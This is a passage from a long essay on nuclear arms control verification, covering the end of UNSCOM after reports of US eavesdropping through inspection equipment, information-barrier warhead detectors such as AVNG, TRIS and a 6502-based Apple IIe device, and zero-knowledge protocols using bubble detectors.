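The model of a host and an inspector who distrust each other also leaves out the supplier. UNSCOM had no reason to spy on an Iraqi army corps, and its chairmen had much to lose if anyone did so in its name, but the government that supplied the equipment had its own quarrel with Iraq. Ekeus had already dealt with one such conflict in 1991, when American team leaders were reporting their findings straight to Washington, and he said he had stopped it. An extra antenna in a relay station was harder to notice than a team leader bypassing his chairman.

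### The end of UNSCOM

UNSCOM had already lost access to Iraq when these stories appeared. Iraq banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring at the end of October. UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country, and the camera system stopped working. According to Gellman's sources, the Americans had abandoned the hidden eavesdropping equipment before that.

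The revelations made it much harder for the inspectors to return. Iraq had said for years that UNSCOM was a cover for American spying, and UNSCOM had said that Iraqi obstruction made intrusive inspections necessary. Gellman concluded that both claims were true. Arms Control Today judged that the January and February reports alone might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. Russia called for UNSCOM to be eliminated. On 4 February, a month before the antenna story, Butler announced that he would not seek another term, though he had faced criticism in the Security Council before any of the spying reports.

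Butler, Ekeus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all worried that the charges would make other arms control agreements harder to verify. The State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, answered that Iraq was a unique case because states join other arms control arrangements voluntarily. That seems a reason for more concern, because Iraq had to admit UNSCOM's equipment under threat of force, while a state that is free to refuse such equipment can cite Iraq as its reason. Iran later made its own accusations about IAEA cameras.

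On 30 January the Security Council had created a panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim to work out how inspections could resume. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. The panel reported on 27 March 1999, less than four weeks after Gellman's article. It wanted monitoring to continue and to be "if anything, more intrusive" than before. But it recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. It also stressed that monitoring should serve only to carry out Security Council resolutions. Springer read both points as a response to the spying reports.

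The first recommendation would have helped only if it covered technicians as well as inspectors, because a UN inspector can still depend on a relay station that a government built and maintains. The second, if applied strictly, would have ruled out the antenna operation, but the people responsible for the operation had not asked for permission.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, UNMOVIC was closer to the rest of the UN system and depended less on Western governments for staff and money. A UN organisation chart shows that it had its own technical support division, responsible for equipment, procurement, communications and security. This went further than the panel's advice on inspectors, since it gave UNMOVIC some capacity to buy and maintain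 its own equipment. The chart does not show how much of that equipment still came from governments, or who serviced it.

UNMOVIC had little chance to try out the new arrangements. The CIA reported that Iraq had dismantled the UN's video monitoring system by August 2000. UNMOVIC's inspectors did not begin work in Iraq until November 2002 (Taylor 2004, *Building on the Experience*), and their work ended in March 2003, the month of the American-led invasion.

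## Measuring warheads behind an information barrier

A warhead detector's measurements themselves contain secrets, whereas the antennas in Iraq's relay stations picked up secrets unrelated to what the cameras filmed. Since the 1990s, American, Russian and British weapons laboratories have built detectors with information barriers, which show the inspector only an agreed result. Several worked as intended in demonstrations, but hosts have had more reason than inspectors to be satisfied with them.

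### What radiation reveals

In July 1989 scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, spent about 20 minutes measuring what was probably a live Soviet warhead. It was on a missile aboard the cruiser *Slava*, moored at Yalta on the Black Sea. The Soviet Academy of Sciences took part with its own instruments. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012), a review of British research in this field, describes what the two teams found.

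The Americans placed a germanium detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, which the detector separates into distinct peaks. The peaks measured on the *Slava* identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the materials that sustain a nuclear explosion. A peak from uranium-232 indicated that the uranium had come from reprocessed reactor fuel. The spectrum also contained information on the mix of isotopes and the uranium's enrichment.

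The Soviet side let the Americans keep the whole spectrum. The spectrum seems not to have revealed sensitive design information, such as the distance between the weapon's two stages, possibly because the Americans could take only one reading. It did not convince everyone, and some people have suggested that the object was not a warhead.

Plutonium-240, an impurity in weapons plutonium, splits spontaneously and releases neutrons. A Soviet helicopter detected these neutrons while flying 30 to 80 metres above the ship. A single fission releases several neutrons almost at once, so an instrument called a neutron multiplicity counter can estimate the amount of plutonium-240 from how often neutrons arrive together. The gamma peaks show the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, which an analyst can combine with this estimate to work out the total mass of plutonium.

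Either reading alone can mislead. For example, a Russian laboratory later made four plutonium sources for testing detectors. One weighed a kilogram and contained about 17% plutonium-240, or 172 grams. Another was weapons-grade, with 6.6% plutonium-240. About 2.6 kilograms of that material would contain the same 172 grams, so a neutron counter by itself could mistake one kilogram of the low-grade plutonium for 2.6 kilograms of the weapons-grade kind.

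Inspectors do badly when they have too little information. In 1967 the US government ran an exercise called Field Test 34, in which inspectors with different levels of access had to tell 40 real weapons from 32 fakes. According to Anderson and colleagues, the inspectors with the least access were right less than half the time, and those with the most were right about 80% of the time. In separate measurements of the plutonium and uranium that came out of dismantlement, the organisers tried to deceive the inspectors 80 times and were caught at most three times. The final report concluded that high certainty would require high access, which would expose classified information. British researchers later thought verification technology had improved enough to try for high confidence without revealing such information.

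### Attributes and templates

One way to limit what the inspector sees is to reduce the measurement to a few attributes, which are agreed properties that the object either has or lacks. The Trilateral Initiative, a US–Russian–IAEA project that ran from 1996 to 2002, chose three for plutonium. The machine had to confirm that plutonium was present, that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, and that the mass exceeded an agreed threshold. A ratio below 0.1 indicates weapons-grade material, because the proportion of plutonium-240 rises the longer plutonium stays in a reactor.

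Attribute tests are attractive because their thresholds are not secret, they need no reference warhead, and the parties can test the machine with unclassified plutonium. But three green lights do not prove that the container holds a weapon. If the mass threshold is two kilograms, a can containing three kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium and nothing else would pass. A real warhead that used only uranium would fail the first test. The Trilateral Initiative could accept these limits because it dealt with surplus weapons material, including plain lumps of plutonium, but the same three attributes would be a poor test for a treaty that counted warheads.

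The mass attribute also depends on assumptions about the object being measured. One American system estimated the minimum mass of plutonium from its gamma rays, and its accuracy depended crucially on a specific set of these assumptions, according to a joint US-British report on 15 years of shared research (National Nuclear Security Administration, 2017). The host may not be willing to reveal whether those assumptions are true for a real warhead.

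The alternative is a template, a stored radiation measurement of an item that both parties accept as genuine. The machine compares each new item with the template and reports whether they match. It does not have to calculate a mass from the radiation, and the agency describes template matching as much faster than most attribute measurements. A match is also stronger evidence than attributes are, because it indicates that the item is the same type as the reference, not only that it contains the right sort of material.

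The template method depends on the reference item being genuine. The designers of CIVET, an early template system from Brookhaven National Laboratory, assumed that the parties could take one from a weapon deployed on a missile or aircraft. That is a sensible source, because a state that armed its missiles with fakes would weaken its own deterrent. A 1997 US Department of Energy study, summarised by Anderson and colleagues, proposed instead that the host assemble a number of objects it declared to be the same type, and that the inspector choose a few. A computer would check that their spectra were alike, without showing the spectra to anyone, and store the average as the template. This would catch a mixture of real and fake items, but if every object were the same fake, the template would match fakes from then on.

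The template also has to be stored and kept secret from one inspection to the next, perhaps for years, whereas an attribute machine can lose all its secret data when the power goes off. The 1997 study proposed locking the template away so that neither party could reach it without the other. CIVET's designers proposed encrypting it with two keys, one for each party, so that neither could read or change it alone. The study also warned that radiation measurements might not distinguish between similar warheads, such as those of the Trident I and Trident II missiles.

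American and British teams jointly measured sealed objects several times between 2001 and 2014. Each instrument could confirm some of an object's attributes, but none could confirm them all. Combining several instruments worked much better, particularly if the team also fired neutrons at the object and measured the response. But the extra measurements increased the risk of releasing classified information, and radiation limits in weapons plants restricted the use of neutron sources.

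### Inside the barrier

The most detailed public design is for a machine called AVNG (attribute verification with neutrons and gamma rays). *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) sets out the specification that American, Russian and IAEA experts had provisionally agreed on for the Trilateral Initiative.

An operator puts a sealed container into a shielded chamber and closes the door. A neutron counter surrounds the container. The version Russia eventually built had 164 tubes of helium-3 gas, according to *Progress of the AVNG System*. A germanium detector records the gamma rays at the same time. The mass calculation needs both sets of data, and collecting them together shortens the time the machine has to hold secret information.

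The signals travel through a shielded cable to a closed metal cabinet, where simple computers without hard drives analyse them. The programs are stored in memory chips that nobody can rewrite, and the measurements go only into volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power stops. The designers also removed every software function the job did not require, which leaves fewer places for secret data to end up and less code for the inspector to check.

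Another component compares the results with the thresholds. Its yes-or-no answers leave the cabinet through a data barrier, a link that can carry only permitted signals, and only in one direction. An optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other would do this. Outside, the inspector sees the answers as red and green lights. The operator uses a few simple switches to send commands in through a similar barrier. The metal enclosures block radio signals in both directions, so nobody can listen to the electronics or send them a hidden command.

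A separate circuit called the security watchdog controls the power. If someone opens a door during a secret measurement, the watchdog cuts the power, which erases the volatile memory. The power cannot come back until the operator has taken the machine out of secure mode and a waiting period has passed. An emergency switch can also cut the power immediately.

The machine has a secure mode for secret items and an open mode for unclassified ones. In open mode the inspector can connect a monitor, see the full measurement and check that the lights agree with it. The shape of the container can set the mode, and otherwise the machine defaults to secure mode. The watchdog does not signal the mode to the measuring electronics. Langner and colleagues argued that the inspector can therefore expect the electronics to behave identically in both modes.

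That argument rules out an electrical signal from the watchdog, but a program designed to cheat might not need one. There are only a few plutonium test sources, and the host knows their spectra. A program could give correct answers when it recognised one of those spectra and false answers otherwise. The inspector therefore still has to examine the chips and the code.

Secrecy also made the machines hard to repair. Two American prototypes had intermittent faults in secure mode that did not occur in open mode. Secure mode provided no diagnostic information, so the engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, behind another one-way barrier so that reading the codes could not alter the measurement. The host would then receive messages that the inspector could not see, from a machine that the inspector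 could not open.

### How much a light can leak

Even a perfectly built barrier may reveal something secret through the result it is meant to show. In *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues tried to measure how much a barrier reveals this way. They work at Sandia, the American weapons laboratory that also studied remote monitoring in Iraq.

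Call the host's secret X and the light Y. A perfect barrier would satisfy

p(X | Y) = p(X),

which means that seeing the light does not change the inspector's estimate of the secret. But this equation is also the definition of two unrelated quantities. If the secret has anything to do with whether the object is genuine, as a warhead's design surely does, a useful light will tend to reveal something about it.

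Reinhardt and colleagues measure the leak by how much the light reduces the inspector's uncertainty about the secret. They express it in bits, where one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The host cannot know what the inspector already believes, so they assume the prior belief that would make the leak largest.

In one simulated example, a genuine item contains caesium-137 and either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88, and the host wants to hide which. The barrier counts gamma rays within a band of energies, and a light shows "valid" if the count is close to a genuine item's. The two genuine versions produce about 1,510 and 1,450 counts per second, and the fakes produce between 1,020 and 1,750. If the valid range is fairly wide and the inspector already knows something about the item, the light can reveal nearly 0.8 of the single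 bit that the host is protecting. An inspector who had narrowed the possibilities to a genuine item with cobalt and a fake with yttrium would learn from the light which isotope was in the container.

Very little of the host's secret information leaks if the valid range extends less than one standard deviation either side of the middle, and Reinhardt and colleagues suggest that this might be a reasonable setting for their example. But a rough calculation from their figures suggests that a genuine item would then fail at least two times in five on a one-second count, giving the inspector frequent false alarms. They acknowledge that their result applies only to this detector and these items, though it does show that the width of the valid range can matter as much to secrecy as the cabinet's shielding.

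### The Trilateral Initiative and the American prototypes

According to Mayhew in *Verification Is Possible*, Russia proposed the Trilateral Initiative. Over six years and nearly 200 meetings, the three parties drafted a model legal agreement and worked out the attribute method, though only for plutonium. They ran out of time to settle costs, the conditions for removing material from monitoring, and how to authenticate the equipment.

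The parties had difficulty deciding who should supply the equipment. If the IAEA supplied it, the United States or Russia would examine it by undisclosed methods, and the IAEA would then have to check that nobody had altered it. A state that found the equipment unacceptable might not explain why or even return it. The parties agreed that they would have to design, build, test and authenticate the equipment together, but the project ended before they could do so.

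In the meantime the Americans built prototypes. In June 1999 they showed one at Los Alamos that combined different solutions to stimulate discussion. These ranged from standard IAEA software on a desktop computer to a custom-made microcomputer with very little software. The prototype led the three parties to write the AVNG specification.

The other prototype was the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier, or AMS/IB. It measured six attributes, including the three from the Trilateral Initiative. American experts demonstrated it to a Russian delegation, separately from the initiative. *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* dates the demonstration to August 2001. Summer 2000 is more likely, because Langner and colleagues give that date and cite a July 2001 conference paper about the demonstration.

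The Americans used a classified plutonium item with foreign weapons experts present, so they trusted the barrier to protect a real secret. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* recounts that the Russian visitors chose a sample of plutonium oxide for a repeat measurement. The Americans also showed that the machine shut down when someone tried to breach the barrier, and then invited the visitors to examine the equipment up close. But the United States had designed and built the machine, and a guided inspection fell far short of authenticating it.

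In 2001 Sandia developed a template machine called the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS). Its computer and information barrier sit inside a steel case designed to reveal tampering. The original version used a commercial analyser outside the case to sort the detector's signals by energy, so anyone who altered the analyser could have fed the computer a false spectrum. Sandia moved the analyser inside the case in 2010.

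In March 2003 American and British specialists used TRIS and several other systems on classified British objects in sealed containers at Aldermaston, Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory. The National Nuclear Security Administration reports that all the systems showed abilities that could be valuable for monitoring dismantlement. Ten years later specialists used a mock warhead containing real fissile material to test how sensitive TRIS templates were. Sensitivity matters because if a template still matched after someone had removed some of the plutonium, inspectors would not detect the removal.

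### The Russian machine at Sarov

American and Russian scientists kept working on AVNG after the Trilateral Initiative ended. Los Alamos paid VNIIEF, the Russian weapons laboratory in the closed city of Sarov, to design and build the machine. It was ready in 2009, about eight years after the parties provisionally agreed on the specification.

Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, called this "much too long". He worked at Lawrence Livermore, one of the American laboratories involved. The two teams spoke by telephone every month and in the early years met twice a year, but many of their members changed during the project. Luke also blamed budgets and policymakers for some of the delay. He thought the host would have to provide the equipment even in a joint project, because it has to meet the safety and security rules of the host's own plant. He considered the project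 proof that adversaries could, with a great deal of work, design such a machine together.

*AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes three days of tests at Sarov in June 2009. The machine and the plutonium were in a secure area, and the American observers were in a conference room in an open area. The observers followed the tests by telephone in the mornings and watched a video of them in the afternoons.

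The Americans therefore had to make sure the video was real. Each morning they handed over an object the Russians could not have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording. They telephoned at times they chose and asked the operators to smile and wave at the camera. Once they also chose which plutonium source the operators would measure next. These precautions guarded well against a prerecorded video, but they could not show what was inside the cabinet.

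The mass threshold was two kilograms. A source with 3.5 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium produced three green lights. The machine also gave the correct pattern for smaller or less pure sources, and for an imitation made of californium and europium, which emits neutrons and a wide range of gamma rays but contains no plutonium. Most of these measurements took place in open mode, where the Americans could compare the lights with the full results. The operators then tried opening a door during a secret measurement, pressing the emergency stop and switching off the circuit breaker. Each time, the machine shut itself down as intended.

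All the plutonium was unclassified. To simulate a secret item, the operators filled in the groove that marked one container as unclassified and ran the machine in secure mode. That container held one kilogram of low-grade plutonium, which should pass the first test and fail the other two. So the only secure-mode measurement that Kondratov and colleagues describe was of an item that did not qualify. They also do not mention measuring the fourth source during the three days, which was at both thresholds, with a mass of two kilograms and a ratio of 0.10. However, the team had tested the thresholds beforehand, according to *Testing the AVNG*.

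Mayhew reports that Russian security officials were satisfied. The American side had less evidence to rely on. Luke wrote that authentication had consisted mainly of joint measurements on plutonium standards, which he considered useful but not ideal. None of the listed tests would have detected a hidden switch. The IAEA would still have had to authenticate the machine before using it.

### Norway plays the nuclear power

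Secrecy matters more when the inspector comes from a country without nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids the recognised nuclear powers from helping other states to acquire nuclear weapons. Britain interprets this to mean that an inspection must not reveal any weapon design information to the inspector. According to Anderson and colleagues, the 2001 attacks on the United States made British officials even stricter, because an inspector might pass information to terrorists.

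Britain and Norway began working on this problem in 2007. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, describes this as the first such joint work between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. The two countries wanted to develop a robust, simple and relatively cheap information barrier that could identify radioactive sources, according to a paper they submitted to the United Nations (2010). This was a more modest task than measuring the mass of plutonium in a warhead. But a small state could much more easily check a simple device it had helped design than a large one supplied by a weapons laboratory.

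They also practised inspections with the roles reversed. Norway played a nuclear power with a warhead to dismantle, and Britain played the inspector from a state without nuclear weapons. They held a preparatory visit in December 2008 and the main inspection in June 2009 at a mock dismantlement plant in Norway, according to the UK government (2010). The reversal kept British secrets out of the exercise and let British experts experience being refused access.

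### The US–UK exercise of 2010–2011

The United States and Britain could rehearse with more realistic material, because a 1958 agreement lets them share classified information about nuclear weapons. If the barrier failed, it would reveal only information the other side was allowed to know. In a 2008 exercise at Burghfield, the plant where Britain assembles and dismantles its warheads, they had no machine to act as the barrier, so a physicist from Lawrence Livermore did the work by hand.

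*Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes the next, more ambitious exercise, in which the United States played a country called Tachonia and Britain played one called Avalonia. The two sides spent 18 months negotiating an agreement, the equipment and the procedures for using it. In November 2011 Tachonia's inspectors came to Burghfield to monitor the dismantling of an Avalonian warhead, represented by a detailed mock-up with real fissile material and simulated explosives.

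To confirm dismantlement, the inspectors had to know that the fissile material had been separated from the explosives and that none of it had gone elsewhere. Detectors alone could not establish this. A strong signal can show that a container holds material, but a weak one does not prove that the container is empty, because shielding may be hiding something. The teams therefore built a "room within a room" around the work, with cameras, seals, tamper-indicating panels and radiation detectors at the exits.

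The two sides clashed over authentication. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes Hauck and Russell's account. The inspectors did not expect to have to explain why they wanted to run a particular test or reject a piece of equipment. The host expected an equal say, partly because a badly handled test could falsely suggest it was cheating. The host's requests for explanations "felt intrusive and controlling" to the inspectors. When the inspectors refused them, the host began to doubt that they sincerely wanted to cooperate.

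These were allies who had worked together on such problems for a decade, and nothing depended on the outcome. Real adversaries would have much more reason to be suspicious. The host's concern was also legitimate. MacArthur and colleagues leave authentication to the inspector, but a host that faces a false accusation has a strong interest in how the inspector reaches its verdict. Giving the host a say would help protect it from mistakes, but would also show it what the inspector looks for.

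### Why no machine has satisfied both sides

MacArthur and colleagues argue that the host's and the inspector's requirements conflict less than they seem to. Of their 14 design principles, ten serve both sides. Two, about protecting secrets when the power is off or the machine breaks, matter mainly to the host, and two, about tampering and unauthorised access, matter mainly to the inspector. None of these four conflicts with the other side's requirements, so the two sides should be able to meet them all if they design the equipment together from the start.

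This is a good argument about design, and the US–UK exercise led both governments to adopt it. In 2013 they began jointly developing a radiation portal monitor, which detects small amounts of fissile material passing through an exit. They planned to demonstrate it in a nuclear weapons facility and use it to practise certification and authentication. It was a sensible place to start because a portal monitor does not have to identify a warhead.

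The host and the inspector can agree on design principles and still need different levels of confidence in the equipment. MacArthur and colleagues note that the host requires total confidence in its certification, while the inspector requires only "appropriate" confidence in its authentication. They offer the inspector's veto over the design as a counterweight, but the veto can only keep an unsatisfactory machine out of service. It does not give the inspector better access to the machine that has measured a warhead.

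The demonstrations show the same imbalance between host and visitor. The United States was satisfied enough with AMS/IB to measure a classified item in front of Russian experts, and Russian security officials were satisfied with AVNG. A host can decide how much shielding and erasure it needs and test the machine in private for as long as it likes. The visitors saw the indicator lights show the correct results and could ask questions. MacArthur and colleagues concede that AVNG explored some of the issues in joint development but was not a true joint development.

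The other reasons are largely political. No treaty has required a warhead detector, so no government has had to decide whether an imperfect one was good enough. Mayhew believes the Trilateral Initiative might have resolved its equipment problems with more time. After walking through a dismantlement scenario, participants in the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) judged that existing technologies, information barriers and procedures offered a way to monitor dismantlement multilaterally, although tough challenges remained. The National Nuclear Security Administration also considers the task technically feasible.

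They are probably right that a treaty could use such a machine, provided that its inspectors did not have to rely on it alone. Warhead inspectors cannot open the container to check, which the Americans did at Votkinsk, and AVNG was too complicated to trust easily. Later researchers have tried to make such machines easier to trust by building a detector around a 1970s processor, or by using zero-knowledge methods, which check an object against a reference without recording the secret.

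## Devices simple enough for both sides to inspect

In the early 2000s, Russian experts came to the United States to see a detector for classified weapon components, and the Americans showed them a green light. One of the Russians said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton professor who works on disarmament, tells this story in Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*. One of his responses was a detector with electronics simple enough for both sides to understand completely.

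### A warhead detector built on an Apple IIe

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes an information barrier that runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, compared with billions in today's processors.

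The detector is a standard sodium iodide crystal, which gives off a flash of light when a gamma ray hits it. A photomultiplier turns the flash into an electrical pulse whose height depends on the gamma ray's energy. Kütt and Glaser built two plug-in cards to connect this detector to the Apple, and published the designs. One card supplies the photomultiplier with high voltage. The other measures the height of each pulse as one of 256 values, so the processor can count the gamma rays detected at each energy.

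A run ends after 262,144 events. At 2,000 events a second, which Kütt and Glaser consider typical for a treaty measurement from a metre away, that takes a little over two minutes. Pieces of welding rod containing thorium surround the crystal, and the program uses their known gamma-ray peak to correct the energy scale. It then merges the 256 channels into twelve broad bins and compares these with a template from a reference item:

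χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the measured count in bin i, Tᵢ is the template's count in the same bin, and the sum runs over all twelve bins. A larger χ² (chi-squared) means the two items are less alike.

Suppose one bin of the template holds 20,000 counts and the same bin for a new item holds 20,600. The bin adds 600² / 20,000 = 18 to the total. Chance alone typically moves a bin this size by about 141 counts, which adds about 1, so a genuine item should score around 11 or 12 over all the bins. Kütt and Glaser set the pass mark at 100, a figure they call arbitrary. The item with the excess of 600 would therefore pass, and a single bin this size would have to be off by somewhat more than 6% to fail the item. Negotiators could choose a lower mark, but that would risk rejecting genuine warheads that differ slightly with age and manufacture.

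Every run stops at the same total, so the test compares the shape of two spectra and not their strength. An item with less radioactive material would take longer to reach the total, and the thorium rods would contribute a larger share of it. The device could therefore detect a large removal, but only indirectly.

Kütt and Glaser made 450 measurements, none of them on uranium or plutonium. They used sodium-22 and caesium-137 to compare the device with a modern commercial system, and found that the two performed essentially the same. For the template test, two small cobalt-60 sources 3.5 centimetres from the crystal stood in for the genuine warhead. The fake was the same cobalt with a caesium-137 source added 14 centimetres away. Across 150 runs on each, the χ² values of the genuine item and the fake were clearly distinct.

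The template was the average of 150 runs on the cobalt, and the total of 450 suggests that the same runs were later counted as genuine items. This matters little for the statistics, since each run made up less than 1% of the average. But it means the test never required the device to accept a second genuine object, as real inspections routinely would.

Earlier designers had wanted simplicity too. Most of them nevertheless ended up with something close to an ordinary PC, as Kütt and Glaser's review of their machines shows:

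| System | Processor | Clock speed | Operating software |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Intel 186 and a programmable chip | 6–25 MHz | Custom |
| AMS/IB | Intel 386 and 486 | 25 and 66 MHz | DOS and Windows |
| TRIS (later version) | AMD 586 and a programmable chip | 133 MHz | DOS |
| UK–Norway barrier | ATmega 2560 | 16 MHz | Custom |
| IBX, Princeton's first prototype | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 866 MHz | Linux |
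| IBX II, the Apple IIe device | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe ROM |

AMS/IB, which the Americans demonstrated to Russian experts, needed five computers. According to *Vintage Verification* (Kütt and Glaser, 2017), the processor in TRIS had about 4 million transistors, nearly a thousand times as many as the 6502. The UK–Norway barrier came closest to the same idea, with a small processor and published software, but its processor was a modern commercial part. The Apple program is about 4,000 bytes, short enough for one person to read in full.

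### What age and size protect against

The designers of the 6502 could not have known that someone would use it to inspect warheads forty years later, with software and circuit boards that did not yet exist. Kütt and Glaser therefore think it implausible that the chip contains an unnoticed flaw, planted or accidental, that would defeat an information barrier. This is a good argument for using an original chip with a known history, because it was finished before anyone had a motive to insert a hardware trojan (a malicious change made in design, manufacture or delivery).

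The other argument for the 6502 is that it is small enough to check completely. "Scientists can literally check every transistor in the circuit," Kütt told Princeton Engineering. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its circuit and built a working copy out of separate transistors. The designer's hand-drawn plan from the 1970s is missing, according to Archaeology Magazine, so an inspector would have to compare a chip with the reconstruction. This is a minor problem, because the current manufacturer estimates that factories may have made up to ten billion 6502s, and each party could check the reconstruction against chips from owners of its own choosing.

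But old chips wear out. The hobbyist site x86.fr describes five 6502s that a thorough tester had marked as defective, two of which passed on simpler testers. The sample is tiny, but a test that misses ordinary faults is unlikely to find a deliberate one. The argument from age does not cover the 6502s still being made, because a factory that fills an inspection agency's order today may know what the chips are for.

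The argument from size is also weaker for newly made copies of old chips. A reader commenting on Hackaday (2018) suggested that someone could hide a modern processor and storage inside such a copy, where an X-ray might miss them. The comment is anonymous and so weak evidence, but the geometry supports it. The 6502's features are about 8 micrometres across, and chipmakers long ago learned to make features less than a hundredth of that size. At a hundredth of the size, a second 6502 would fit into a square about 40 micrometres wide, or one ten-thousandth of the chip's area. The inspector would have to search the whole chip for features far smaller than any that belong there.

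Kütt and Glaser hope to use high-resolution X-ray microscopy for this. The method can reveal very fine detail, but *Nothing can hide from ptychographic X ray laminography* (IEEE Spectrum, 2022) describes a team that first cut a cylinder 10 micrometres wide out of a modern processor because this greatly simplified the work. More than 200,000 such cylinders would fit into the area of a 6502, and a chip with a hole in it cannot go into the detector. Kütt and Glaser's other suggestion, to confirm the age or origin of the parts directly, looks more promising, because if the parties could prove that a chip was forty years old, they would not need to look for modern circuits inside it.

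The rest of the device is newer than its processor. The high-voltage supply is a commercial module, which Kütt and Glaser chose mainly for safety and say they could replace with simple parts. The chip that converts pulses into numbers is a more serious weakness. A doctored chip could feed the 6502 a recorded spectrum, and the processor would correctly compare that recording with the template. The crystal and photomultiplier also come from a commercial supplier. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, pointed out that security schemes usually rely on the sensor itself being trustworthy, and built a passive neutron sensor designed to be impossible to copy.

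The program is the newest part, and the people who write it know what it is for. Its small size makes it easier to inspect, but people can hide a great deal in a short program. Entrants in the Underhanded C contest compete to write innocent-looking code that misbehaves, and *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) cites the contest's lessons for arms control. It also cites Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Fuzz testing, which feeds a system many varied inputs to try to provoke hidden behaviour, would work better on a 4,000-byte program than on Windows, but it still cannot try every input.

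The host would have its own objections to the prototype, because it can save spectra on a floppy disk and displays results on a monitor. A field version would need to have no disk drive, display only a few lights, and protect the stored template. Kütt and Glaser are considering punched cards for both the program and the template. The inspector could read the program cards in full, and the host could take away the template card before anyone else handled the machine.

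The host would probably still insist on supplying the device. According to the TRIS manual, which Kütt and Glaser quoted in their 2017 slides, the host had to provide the equipment because protecting classified information was the more important requirement. Simpler electronics give the inspector less to check, but they do not stop a host from swapping a board the night before an inspection.

### New chips with open designs

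A vintage processor would be too slow for many other monitoring jobs, which is one reason to want a modern chip that both sides can inspect. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), a paper on building secure areas inside processors, lists three requirements for an open chip: open design software, an open description of the factory's manufacturing process, and a factory that will let the designers publish the result. It cites the SIMPLE-Crypto Association, whose members have built an encryption circuit with strong protection against side channels. The association wants hardware to follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. In 2001, Geelhood asked for the same openness in arms control equipment.

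With an open design, engineers can also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the design follows its specification for every possible input, which is much stronger than testing. A circuit that waited for a secret signal and then changed the answer would violate a complete specification, so the proof would fail. Small processors suit the method best because the proof becomes harder as the design grows.

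A formal proof applies to the chip's design, but the factory may have made something else, so the inspector still has to compare the finished chip with the design, as with a newly made 6502. A proof about the chip's logic also does not cover its radio emissions or power use unless the engineers included them in the specification. Formal verification would therefore do more to protect an inspector against hidden switches in the design than to protect a host against leaks.

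### Detectors that start with the answer half filled in

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why. In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston applied the idea to warheads, using detectors with no electronics. Each detector is a tube of gel containing droplets of superheated liquid. A fast neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a bubble that stays visible. A second exposure adds bubbles to those left by the first.

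The parties first agree on a total, which is the number of bubbles a detector would collect if nothing stood between it and the neutron source. The inspector announces the angles and detector positions she wants. The host knows its own warhead, so it can work out how many bubbles the neutrons passing through will produce at each position. In private, it exposes each detector to enough neutrons to make up the difference:

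preload + expected count = agreed total

The host covers the detectors so that nobody can see the preload. The inspector then chooses which to place behind a trusted reference warhead and which behind the item she is testing. If the two objects match, every detector reaches the agreed total, which the inspector already knows.

According to Glaser (2015), the simulations in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) used an agreed total of 5,000 for a detector position, or pixel. If the secret count for a pixel is 1,800, the host preloads 3,200, and a genuine warhead brings the total to about 5,000. Neutrons arrive at random, so the total typically varies by its square root, about 71. A fake that gives 2,100 would bring it to 5,300, about four standard deviations too high.

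The preload must also vary randomly. If the host put exactly 3,200 bubbles into the detector every time, the only scatter would come from the secret count of 1,800, about 42 either way. An inspector who saw enough repeats could then calculate that count from the scatter. With a random preload, the scatter is 71 whatever the secret count is.

A cheating host could set a detector's preload to 2,900 to match the fake warhead. But if the inspector puts that detector behind the reference warhead, it will finish at 4,700, about four standard deviations too low. With one reference, one fake and a matching preload for each, the inspector's choice of detector exposes the cheating about half the time. Glaser put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

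Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, worked out the odds for larger groups. Let n be the number of items, including one reference, and β the chance that a mismatched item and preload pass anyway. The best a cheating host can do in one round is

1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With ten items and β at 0.1, this gives 0.19. A host that had replaced all nine declared warheads with fakes would therefore take a considerable risk in even one round, and the inspector can ask for more rounds.

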